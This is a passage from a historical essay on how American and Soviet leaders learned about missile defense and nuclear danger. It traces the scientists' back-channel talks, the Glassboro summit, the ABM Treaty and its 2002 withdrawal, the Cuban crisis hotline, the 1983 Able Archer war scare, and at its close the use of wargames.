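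The evidence is weakest for the claim that the scientists' advice changed the decision. Evangelista himself lists other influences on Soviet-American cooperation, such as rough equality in weapons, the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin was still defending missile defense in June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur. Kubbig (1998), a German study of little-used sources on the conferences, finds that the meetings were important for communication but had clear limits. The scientists may well have made it easier for leaders who already wanted an agreement to accept this one. We would need better records to show that the leaders would have refused it without them.

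### Whether the idea was an American export

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler presents an evolutionary model in which American experts developed arms control, their government chose it, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. He argues that domestic expertise mattered most. Evangelista gives more weight to the ties between American and Soviet scientists, and to the Soviet scientists' access to their own government.

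Adler is right that Ruina and Gell-Mann had both worked out the argument in the United States before they went to Udaipur, so the Pugwash scientists did not invent it together. He is less convincing about the order of events, because American scientists presented the argument to Soviet colleagues while their own government was still developing a missile defense and had not settled its policy. A few American officials had begun to sound out Moscow, but Gell-Mann's report was kept in safes, so for a time Soviet delegates could hear the argument from him and Ruina more easily than most American officials could read it.

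Calling it an "export" also leaves out the Soviet contribution. When Dobrynin suggested in 1966 that the two countries limit offensive and defensive weapons together, Foster was unenthusiastic. By the end of 1967 Doty's group had accepted the idea, and the 1972 agreements covered both kinds of weapons. The Soviet scientists don't deserve all the credit, because Wiesner told them that the American government was now willing to talk on the same terms.

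In 1983, after President Reagan announced a plan for a new missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov formed a committee to oppose it. Velikhov had taken over Artsimovich's fusion program and Millionshchikov's post at the Academy. He told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the old dialogue, this time with Soviet scientists trying to convince Washington through American scientists. His committee published a book arguing that cheap countermeasures could defeat defenses in space. According to von Hippel, the book had almost no direct effect on the American debate, but it helped persuade Gorbachev not to build a matching system.

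## From the Glassboro summit to the ABM Treaty

By early 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, had heard the argument against missile defense and disliked it. In London that February, the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt. Kosygin called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy," because Washington seemed to object to defenses because offensive weapons were cheaper. But he said he fully understood that one side's defenses would stimulate the other to build more offensive weapons. He also said that he did not want to develop missile defenses because they were very costly, and that his government had made no final decision. *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), held by the National Security Archive, contains an American diplomat's notes from the British record of the talk.

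According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), Americans first put the argument to Soviet leaders at the Glassboro summit that June, and it baffled them. But the London talk shows that Kosygin already knew the argument. At Glassboro he was resisting it on behalf of a government that had not made up its mind.

### A divided White House

President Johnson's government was also undecided. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records that Johnson met his military chiefs and a group of scientists that day. General Earle Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to protect 25 cities with a system called Nike-X. He thought it would limit the damage from an attack, make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis and stabilize the nuclear balance.

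All four current and former presidential science advisers in the room opposed him. George Kistiakowsky thought even a small system would create irresistible pressure for a larger one. Jerome Wiesner said he had spent much of his working life on air and missile defenses and now believed the offense would always win.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara expected the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to more than cancel any protection from an American missile defense. The official estimate for defending 25 cities was $13 billion, but he thought the real cost would be $40 billion over ten years. A "thin" system, at $4.2 billion or somewhat more, could stop a few Chinese missiles or an accidental launch, and it might push Moscow to negotiate. He called the case for it "marginal" and warned that the government would find it virtually impossible to stop building once it started. An agreement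 with Moscow would have spared President Johnson from having to choose between his generals and his scientists.

### Lunch at Glassboro

Johnson and Kosygin met at a state college in Glassboro, New Jersey, on June 23 and 25, 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarizes what they said about missile defense. On the first morning, Johnson complained that nothing had happened since Moscow agreed to talks three months earlier. Kosygin answered that far more of the world's tension came from offensive weapons, which had developed "beyond reason," than from defenses.

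At lunch McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans would consider the whole arms race, which was roughly what McNamara had just offered. But he also complained that McNamara had seemed to take a commercial approach to the problem in a recent speech. That afternoon Kosygin said he was still shocked that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

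McNamara argued that a rival could offset a defense for less than it cost to build, and probably would. Kosygin took this as advice to buy whatever killed people most cheaply. But he had raised a serious objection in London, where he argued that money saved on defenses would go into offensive weapons.

On June 25 Johnson asked again when and where McNamara could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin replied that cutting military budgets was an academic subject while the Vietnam War continued, and that he wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East first. He also repeated his claim that the Americans wanted to limit only defenses, although Johnson had corrected him on this two days earlier.

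McNamara almost certainly gave his talk on June 23. Sources disagree about the date, since the delegations had lunch together on both days of the summit, as the Office of the Historian notes. A photo caption from the National Security Archive gives June 25. Read's summary gives June 23, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the second lunch lists McNamara as present but contains no presentation by him.

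Kosygin's remarks in London are a safer guide to what he thought than the line writers often attribute to him, that defense is moral and offense immoral. Read's summary contains nothing like it. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet negotiator, uses almost the same words in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, but to describe the general Soviet view in the mid-1960s.

In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, privately told Llewellyn Thompson, his American counterpart in Moscow, that Johnson had made a mistake at the summit by having McNamara speak in front of so many people. Dobrynin thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two of them talked alone. Thompson, whose letter is in the National Security Archive (1967), pointed out that the lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin said that diplomats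 struggled to argue for an agreement because its opponents could raise technical points that a diplomat couldn't answer. Thompson was sure that by opponents he meant the Soviet military.

A private talk might therefore have gone better, as the quieter conversations at Pugwash had. But it probably would not have produced an agreement, because Kosygin could hardly settle an issue over lunch that his government was still debating.

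### Sentinel and the agreement to talk

McNamara soon lost part of the argument in Washington. In a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, he warned against the "mad momentum" of the arms race, then announced that the United States would build the thin system against China. A 1968 CBS broadcast, republished as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), put the cost of this system, called Sentinel, at $5 billion. McNamara told reporters in the fall of 1967 that a separate Army organization would keep developing Nike-X to protect cities from large attacks, according to a transcript from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025).

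The defense secretary had accepted the case against missile defense, but his government had not. Sentinel looks more like tactical adaptation than the result of strategic reasoning. James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, had told Johnson in January that the thin system was the most sensible choice if politics required a first step.

Moscow agreed to negotiate nine months after the San Francisco speech. Timerbaev recalls that Johnson and Kosygin exchanged messages shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968. They agreed to announce that day that they would hold talks on limiting both offensive missiles and defenses against them, the combination Moscow had told Dobrynin to explore in 1966. The treaty gave them a reason to make an announcement, because it committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

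On the night of August 20, Soviet troops and their allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and plans for another summit collapsed. Johnson kept trying. The Office of the Historian's *Strategic Arms Control and the Abortive Summit July-December 1968* lists instructions that the White House gave Thompson on September 5. Thompson expected Soviet leaders to ask whether Washington was ready to go forward, and he wanted to know how to answer. Richard Nixon's victory in November ended the effort. SALT opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, more than a year late. The delay adds to the learning lag, although it had nothing to do with what officials believed about missile defense.

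### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

In the spring of 1969, Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was to have 12 sites, some of them placed to defend missile silos. Someone wrote by hand on a memo, *Modified Sentinel System* (Kissinger, 1969), that the Soviets had "closed the gap" and wanted to talk. Cameron attributes these words to Nixon, who wanted as many weapons programs as possible under way so that he could use them in bargaining.

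Henry Kissinger, now the national security adviser, rejected a central part of the theory of stability. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a complete ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest," because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing stronger retaliation might lose resolve in a crisis. Schelling and his colleagues had wanted both sides to be able to retaliate because it would make leaders hesitate. William Burr published the memo in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), along with many other declassified papers from the negotiations.

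Many senators thought Safeguard was too expensive and would not work. The Senate split evenly over it in August 1969, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to save it. The Department of State warned in January 1970 that the Russians might lose almost all their incentive to limit missile defenses if they saw little chance of Safeguard going ahead.

By then the Soviet Union had changed its position. At Helsinki its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that missile defenses were destabilizing. Less than three years earlier, Kosygin had told the British that mankind could live in peace if every country perfected them. Kissinger missed the change and advised Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system against attacks by other countries. Nixon wrote on the memo, "This is what they will insist on."

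In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr suspects that the White House expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped it get money from Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegation was interested and firmly accepted in August.

The Americans then spent a year trying to withdraw their own offer. In March 1971 they proposed four sites to protect American missiles and one to protect Moscow. The Soviet delegates thought this absurd, and the Americans came down to three sites and then two. Kissinger's staff had already estimated that four sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles from the worst attack they could foresee for 1979. In August 1971 Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, by then a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites." He kept them in the proposal because the administration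 had asked Congress to fund them and because they put pressure on Moscow.

The head of the American delegation, Gerard Smith, took the theory more seriously. He favored banning missile defenses, but Nixon had forbidden him to propose a ban. He also appealed to Nixon to restrict defenses not yet invented, such as lasers in space. The Joint Chiefs objected, and Kissinger wanted to postpone the matter because such weapons would not be practical until the 1980s. The deputy defense secretary, David Packard, sided with Smith, and Nixon gave way in August. The treaty's ban on developing defenses at sea, in the air and in space comes from this decision.

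Kissinger and Dobrynin had meanwhile been meeting secretly to break a deadlock over offensive weapons. On May 20, 1971, the two governments announced that they would negotiate a treaty on missile defense together with some limits on offensive weapons. A year later they signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054.

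The freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. According to Cameron, the Nixon administration counted on a lead in warheads, with about 3,200 MIRVs by the time the freeze ran out in 1977. So Kosygin had a point in London when he said that limiting defenses would leave money for offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty did not stop the arms race, though it removed one reason to build more warheads, and without it there might have been even more.

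### Why Moscow accepted limits

The simplest explanation for the Soviet Union's acceptance of the treaty is that the defenses around Moscow didn't work well. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for them, probably because it recognized that a determined attacker could overwhelm or exhaust them. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet defenses likewise describes Soviet acceptance of the treaty as an acknowledgment that defense had fallen behind offense. The defenses were also expensive, as Kosygin had said in 1967. But a government can stop building an ineffective or expensive weapon on its own, and needs a treaty only if it also wants to stop another country from building one.

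The Soviet Union wanted to stop Safeguard, which used more advanced technology than the Soviet system. Cameron calls American missile defenses the area of greatest Soviet concern. This fits the history of the negotiations, in which each side usually pressed hardest for limits on whatever the other did better. In the late 1960s the United States was far ahead in offensive missiles and mainly wanted to limit defenses, while the Soviet Union was making progress on defenses and mainly wanted to limit offensive missiles. By 1971 the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly and faced an American defense program, and the two countries' priorities had largely reversed.

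Parity, or rough equality in missiles, helps explain the timing. While the Soviet Union was far behind, an agreement might have kept it there. Once it had nearly caught up, negotiating as an equal also brought it prestige. The historian Vladislav Zubok, cited by Cameron, considers this part of Moscow's motive. But parity doesn't explain why the lasting agreement was about defenses.

A desire for almost any agreement explains the American position better than the Soviet one. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his policy on Vietnam or China and needed a success somewhere. Congress was also unlikely to pay for all of Safeguard, so he was giving up a system he probably couldn't have completed. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), the White House expected critics to say that the treaty left the country with a "worthless" defense of its missiles and a useless one for Washington.

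Fear of American technology best fits the Soviet side's behavior, but it does not rule out learning. If Soviet leaders had thought that missile defenses neutralized nuclear war, as Kosygin suggested in London, they would have had less reason to object to American ones. To fear Safeguard, they had to believe that a defense could threaten their ability to retaliate. Ruina and Gell-Mann had been telling Soviet scientists this since 1964. They had also argued that the Soviet Union's own defenses were dangerous because they would provoke the Americans, which was harder to accept.

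### Whether either government had learned

The Soviet government does better on the five tests of learning in the 1980s than in 1972. It gave up little in 1972, since it kept the defenses around Moscow and had already cut back its plans for them. Its policy also changed as the balance of power changed.

Private records from 1972 don't settle whether Soviet leaders believed that missile defenses were destabilizing. Kosygin's remarks in London and Timerbaev's memoir show that some senior people understood the argument, but not that they believed it. In *Pravda told the truth*, Tigay (2012) compared Soviet newspapers with the transcripts of private negotiations and found the same themes and language in both, including criticism of American defenses as destabilizing. This suggests sincerity, but the negotiators were talking to Americans, so it may only show that Moscow kept its messages consistent.

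Later events are more informative. After President Reagan proposed a defense partly based in space in 1983, Soviet officials argued that such a shield would encourage the United States to strike first. They were applying the theory to a new technology, but the argument also suited them because the Americans were ahead again. A better test came in December 1989, when Nazarkin took eight leading Soviet scientists to two laboratories working on Reagan's program. He believed the Americans wanted to draw Moscow into building its own shield. The scientists were fascinated, but Soviet policy did not change, because officials thought a race in defenses would be ruinous and would not make the country safer. Money was scarce by then, so even this episode isn't conclusive.

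Some critics doubted that Moscow had learned anything. Fisher (1989), in *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, argued that the Soviet Union had barely slowed its work on defenses after 1972, and noted that Moscow had just admitted building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense and Space Talks* claimed that the Soviets had never accepted American ideas of deterrence. The radar is real evidence for the critics' view. Continued research is weaker evidence, because the treaty allowed much of it and a government may want insurance in case its rival breaks out of the treaty.

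By 1972 the Soviet government had probably learned that it could not protect the country from a large missile attack at a reasonable price. This was simple learning, because the government still wanted that protection. Some officials, such as Timerbaev's superior Novikov, had also concluded that trying to build a defense would provoke the other side, but that view seems to have become widely held only in the 1980s. Counting from 1964, Soviet leaders therefore took about eight years to learn the simpler lesson and closer to twenty to learn the harder one.

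Nixon and Kissinger learned less. In June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress that the treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. Three years earlier he had privately opposed a ban because it would make Soviet retaliation easier, and in 1971 he had wanted missile sites he could not justify. He and Nixon mostly adapted to pressure from the Senate and to Nixon's need for a success. McNamara and Smith had learned, but McNamara left office in 1968 and Smith worked for people who did not share his view. Some of the Soviet officials who had worked on the treaty may have believed in its reasoning more firmly than Nixon did when it was signed.

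### The withdrawal of 2002

Because Smith had won the argument over future weapons, Reagan's plan conflicted with the treaty. His administration reinterpreted the text to permit tests of defenses in space, and Soviet negotiators insisted on the treaty "as it was signed and ratified in 1972." In the 1990s the Clinton administration returned to the traditional reading. The treaty thus lasted for years under presidents who cared little for the idea behind it.

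The pressure to leave the ABM Treaty came largely from Congress, as the security scholar Steven Miller explains in an essay in *The Global Politics and Strategy of Missile Defense* (Miller, Baranovsky and colleagues, 2002). Senate Republicans pushed for missile defense throughout the 1990s, and in 1999 Clinton signed a law committing the country to deploy it as soon as the technology was ready. For many in his administration, Miller writes, the plan was "a domestic political necessity in search of a plausible strategic rationale." President George W. Bush gave Russia notice of withdrawal on December 13, 2001.

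Bush's officials argued that the lesson of 1972 no longer applied. The Soviet Union was gone, Russia was not an enemy and could not afford a new arms race, and the planned defenses were meant for small numbers of missiles from countries such as North Korea. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said, "Arms control treaties are not for friends." In Levy's terms, they had revised their diagnosis of the situation, which did not require them to reject the old theory of cause and effect.

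Russian planners still had grounds to fear that even a limited American missile defense might stop whatever Russian forces survived a first strike. Their warning systems were decaying, many of their forces were at low readiness, and their arsenal was likely to shrink just as American defenses grew. Miller reported that many Americans dismissed this fear as Cold War thinking, but he considered it reasonable for anyone responsible for Russia's deterrent.

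Before signing the START treaty on offensive weapons in 1991, Moscow said it might leave the treaty if the ABM Treaty collapsed. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START but abandoned START II, a later agreement that had never taken effect. Bush's supporters could take this mild response as proof that the old arms race was over, but Russia was so short of money that it might have responded mildly whatever its leaders believed.

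## Learning from frightening events: Cuba in 1962 and the war scare of 1983

Soviet officials needed years of argument before they accepted even part of the case against missile defense. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took only ten months to set up an emergency link between their capitals. Fear can evidently speed up learning, but people who live through the same scare may draw opposite lessons from it, and some people never find out that they were in danger.

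### Cuba and the hotline

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. After an American spy plane photographed them in October, President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Anatoly Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the historian Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), that at no other time in the Cold War had the superpowers run a real risk of fighting each other.

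Both leaders became more cautious. Two days after the crisis ended, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, suggesting that they use the moment to settle other disputes, including the one over nuclear testing. In a speech at American University in June 1963, Kennedy said that nuclear powers must avoid forcing an opponent to choose between a humiliating retreat and nuclear war.

Others drew different lessons from the Cuban crisis. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and the Soviet missile force grew quickly in the following years. Many Americans decided that standing firm had worked, but they didn't know that Kennedy had also promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which his advisers concealed for years.

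The hotline dealt with a simpler problem, the slowness of communication between Moscow and Washington. Khrushchev's message of October 26, the first clear sign of a compromise, took about half a day to reach Washington through the American embassy in Moscow. Two days later Moscow broadcast its acceptance of the terms over the radio to save time. The United States had suggested better emergency communications at disarmament talks that April, but nothing had come of it. The two governments signed a hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, and the line began working on August 30. It carried typed messages by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

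The hotline was a case of simple learning, and an unusually easy one. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both suffered from slow messages during the Cuban crisis, the hotline cost little, and neither leader had to give up a weapon or trust the other. By contrast, the nuclear ideas compared earlier took a median of ten years to shape an agreement.

### The Soviet watch for a surprise attack

The Soviet leaders of the early 1980s had lived through Germany's surprise attack of 1941, and in 1983 they had new reasons to worry. In March President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and in October American troops invaded Grenada. NATO was also about to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Herbert Meyer, a senior CIA official, wrote in a memo that the missiles could reach Moscow in about ten minutes.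 Nate Jones summarizes the memo in the third part of *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), a collection of declassified documents.

Yuri Andropov ran the KGB before he became Soviet leader in November 1982. Under him, the agency began an effort to detect preparations for an American first strike. It was called RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Its planners wanted a computer to combine many small observations into a warning. The possible signs included unusually full parking lots, former presidents arriving in Washington, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

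A system like this can frighten the people who use it. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that stations abroad had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow could take the reports as confirmation and ask for more. A 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence, described such a cycle. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), the study also reported that a Soviet computer model with 40,000 weighted factors put Soviet power in 1984 at only 45 percent of American power.

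Miles, who used East German and Czechoslovak archives, doubts that RYaN had much influence in 1983. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and its planners did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, considered it a waste of time. So RYaN probably could not have led Soviet leaders to start a war that autumn. But they would hardly have started it if they had thought a surprise attack impossible.

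### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO headquarters across Europe practiced the procedures for ordering the use of nuclear weapons. This exercise, Able Archer 83, involved staffs rather than field troops. It ended a series of autumn maneuvers for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe.

The second part of Jones's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013) includes NATO's summary of the scenario. Orange, which stands for the Soviet bloc, invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, attacks NATO along its whole front and uses chemical weapons. Blue, which is NATO, fires nuclear weapons at fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. Orange keeps advancing, so Blue fires more on the morning of November 11, and the exercise ends.

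NATO held an Able Archer exercise every year, but the 1983 exercise had some new features. It used new message formats, and its script took forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert. Earlier scripts had started at general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Officers repeatedly called B-52 missions "strikes," a slip that Soviet eavesdroppers could have misread. But according to NATO's summary, the exercise involved less simulated nuclear activity than in previous years. Reagan and other leaders also stayed out of it to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

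The Soviet military reacted more strongly than it had to earlier exercises. An extract from the advisory board's report, published by the Office of the Historian, describes more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights. Parts of at least two air armies went on alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air units suspended their other flights from November 4 to 10, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. On November 8 or 9 Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a heightened alert at American bases. The Soviet alert was over by November 11.

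Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw some of these signs and decided against raising the American alert level. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed," because nobody had told him what such Soviet behavior might mean. If he had raised the alert level, Soviet commanders would have seen American aircraft preparing for war during an exercise that rehearsed one. They might then have raised their own alert further, and each side could have mistaken the other's precautions for an attack.

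### Whether Moscow expected an attack

The board wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but it found it hard to gauge how concerned they were. Miles argues that policymakers never took the possibility seriously.

He has a good deal of evidence. An East German military report accurately described the scenario in advance and said that the nuclear phase served the exercise's purposes and did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. East Germany's best spy at NATO saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognize a real order. The Politburo would have had to approve a preemptive strike, but at its first meeting after the exercise, on November 15, it discussed only domestic matters. By contrast, it had held an emergency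 meeting the day after the Korean airliner went down.

Miles also points to September 26, when a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm as false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Commanders who expected an attack would probably have argued with him.

Many accounts of a near-catastrophe rely on Gordievsky's memories, including his memory of an urgent telegram that researchers have not found in the archives. Miles thinks Gordievsky misread routine reports of rumors. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, said Gordievsky made up such stories to improve his standing in the West.

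This evidence is stronger for the political leaders than for the military, and the most relevant Russian archives are still closed. Officials' recollections can also depend on the interviewer's questions. Akhromeyev said he didn't remember Able Archer, but he also said Soviet officers had considered the larger autumn maneuvers the most dangerous NATO exercises. In February 1984 Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote in a confidential General Staff journal that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. The National Security Archive (2025) quotes his article as a sign of genuine fear.

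Miles attributes the alerts to routine signaling and extra readiness for the Soviet national holiday on November 7. That may account for some of them, but a holiday seems an unlikely reason to move nuclear weapons to combat units. Some commanders probably took precautions against an attack that they thought unlikely but possible. No available evidence shows that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a first strike. The danger came more from how nervous officers on both sides might have responded to each other.

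### What Reagan concluded

Reagan had said publicly since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, but the events of 1983 made the idea more vivid to him. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." That autumn Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed him on the American plan for nuclear war. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience" and later wrote that parts of it had resembled the film.

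Reagan's view of the Soviet leaders changed more. On November 18, a week after Able Archer, he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, "without being in any way soft on them," that nobody intended to do so.

It isn't clear what prompted the entry. The Office of the Historian found no document showing that anyone had told Reagan about the Soviet alert by then. But two days earlier his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, had written him a memo saying that people returning from the Soviet Union all reported great anxiety. Reagan could have reached his conclusion from that memo without hearing about the exercise.

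McFarlane's later accounts conflict. In 2009 he told Jones that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from November 8 to 14. That is hard to believe, because American intelligence learned the extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise. In McFarlane's earlier version, recorded in 1988, Reagan thought that the Soviets were either paranoid or faking fear to influence him, and that he should ignore it either way. Reagan's diary also uses the word "paranoid," so this version may be partly right. But Reagan did not want to ignore the fear when he wrote the entry. He was discussing a private channel to Moscow with Secretary of State George Shultz, and a diary from that week is better evidence than McFarlane's memory five years later.

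On January 16, 1984, Reagan called in a televised speech for a serious dialogue with the Soviet Union. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and discovering how much they had in common. He had reasons besides the war scare to sound conciliatory, since he faced an election that year and could say his military build-up now let him negotiate from strength. Work on a dialogue had also begun before the scare. The State Department's *Press Release* (2021) on its documents for the period describes officials developing a four-part agenda for talks with Moscow, with Shultz pushing for more dialogue throughout the crises of 1983.

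In June 1984, Reagan was still unsure whether the Soviets feared the United States. He wrote that he had some good reason to believe they were plotting against it, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat." He wanted to meet the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, to find out. In his 1990 memoir, he dropped the "maybe" and wrote that many top Soviet officials had truly feared an American first strike.

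Reagan probably learned, in Levy's diagnostic sense. He came to see Soviet leaders as possibly frightened as well as hostile, which gave him another reason to talk to them. But this belief did not lead him to give anything up. He deployed the Pershing missiles on schedule and kept the Strategic Defense Initiative, though both worried Moscow.

If Miles is right about Able Archer, Reagan may have learned something useful from a danger that was smaller than it looked. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account and argues that the exercise may have mattered most through its effect on Reagan. He compares Reagan to Nixon, whose mistaken belief that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War shaped what he did later. Reagan was luckier in his mistake, if it was one, because reassuring a rival who isn't afraid does little harm.

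### What the agencies concluded

The CIA took the war scare less seriously than the president did. On December 30, 1983, its analysts wrote that Moscow was playing up the danger of war to stop the new missiles and divide NATO. The British, who had Gordievsky's reports, were more worried, and their ambassador raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger at the State Department. According to Eagleburger, the department's intelligence bureau responded with a skeptical account meant to discourage them. Some Americans suspected that the British only wanted Reagan to tone down his speeches.

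British concern led to a formal intelligence estimate in May 1984. In it, analysts said they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, but on the last page they admitted that they had inadequate information about how the Soviets interpreted American and allied exercises. The version for NATO allies left out Able Archer, so the countries that had taken part in the exercise could not learn from that version that Soviet forces had gone on alert.

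William Casey, the director of the CIA, read the evidence differently. On June 19, 1984, he warned Reagan and other senior officials of a "rather stunning array of indicators" of growing Soviet aggressiveness. He reasoned that bluster is easy, but the Soviet Union had also taken expensive steps by no longer lending troops for the harvest and by delaying troop rotations, so its expressions of concern were probably at least partly real. The test of whether a government accepts a cost uses the same reasoning. Reagan called the events "really scary." The next day two of Casey's analysts suggested that he tell colleagues he had not meant to imply any immediate danger, and an August estimate repeated the judgment made in May.

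Perroots reopened the question in January 1989, as he was retiring as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He sent a letter around the government asking what might have happened if American forces had gone on alert in 1983. Two senior CIA officials replied that it had been "a worrisome episode" and that his concerns were partly legitimate. The advisory board then interviewed more than 75 people and reported in February 1990. It found that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" and that the 1984 estimates had been overconfident. It thought the analysts had made a grave error in assuming that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States would not start a war.

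The board relied almost entirely on American and British sources, and if Miles is right, the analysts of 1984 judged the Soviet leadership more accurately than the board did. But the analysts were overconfident either way, because they wrote "believe strongly" in an estimate where they also acknowledged a large gap in what they knew. The government took almost six years to say so officially, and the public could not read the report until October 2015.

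### The deleted pages

In February 2021 the State Department published Perroots's letter, the CIA's reply and the 1988 record of McFarlane's memories in a 15-page appendix to a volume of its official history of American foreign policy. The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022 and came back in January 2025 without the appendix. Jones reported the deletion in the *Washington Post* in November 2025 (*State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*). He and a colleague compared the other volumes online with archived copies and found no similar case.

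A department spokesperson said the deletion resulted from Jones's own attempt to obtain the original of Perroots's letter. The CIA had refused to release it, and the courts had upheld the refusal. The appeals court had not addressed the removal of pages that were already public. The committee of outside historians that oversees the series might have objected, but the change does not appear in its minutes, and the White House dismissed all nine members in April 2025.

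The National Security Archive has put copies of the deleted pages online. They contain evidence on both sides of the argument over whether the scare changed Reagan's mind, including McFarlane's 1988 account, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that it did.

### What fear added to argument

Schelling had explained in 1958 how two governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. Anyone in Reagan's administration could have read him, but Reagan wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had taken it for granted that the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable. They understood that a frightened country might attack, but did not imagine that their own country was causing the fear. In Schelling's argument the two sides are interchangeable. Officials probably find this the hardest part to apply, because they know their own intentions and assume that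 everyone else does too.

In 1983, reports of real Soviet anxiety from spies and returning travelers did more to correct this than a general theory could. The reports convinced President Reagan before they convinced his analysts. He could act on a suspicion because he only had to talk to the Soviets to find out whether they were afraid. The analysts had to reach a conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and they feared falling for propaganda.

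Fear is still an unreliable way for governments to learn. After the Cuban crisis it helped produce both the hotline and a larger Soviet arsenal, and in 1983 it affected only the people who knew there was a danger. NATO's historian later interviewed several senior participants in Able Archer, and none of them remembered a scare. Governments also can't arrange a real crisis to learn from it, though American officials tried a safer method in June 1983 with a wargame called Proud Prophet.

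## Wargames and tabletop exercises

Officials can practice for a nuclear crisis through wargames and tabletop exercises. In a wargame, players make decisions for the two sides of an invented conflict, and each side responds to what the other does. A tabletop exercise is a simpler version in which people take the roles of decision-makers and talk through what they would do. NDU Press (2014) describes wargames as a way to give commanders both experience and information. One good game may be enough to provide experience, but information about how a real war would go is much harder to get, because a game's result depends on its players and rules as well as on real-world conditions.

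### How a game can teach

In a wargame for officials about a blockade of a city, the organizers set the starting situation, each side's forces and what each side knows. Two teams then write down what they would do. A control team works out how the two plans interact, adds outside events, and gives each team only the news it would plausibly have received. The teams then choose their next moves. Benjamin Harris, who helps run a wargaming group at MIT, calls this a "structured-unstructured environment" because the rules limit the moves but teammates argue freely.

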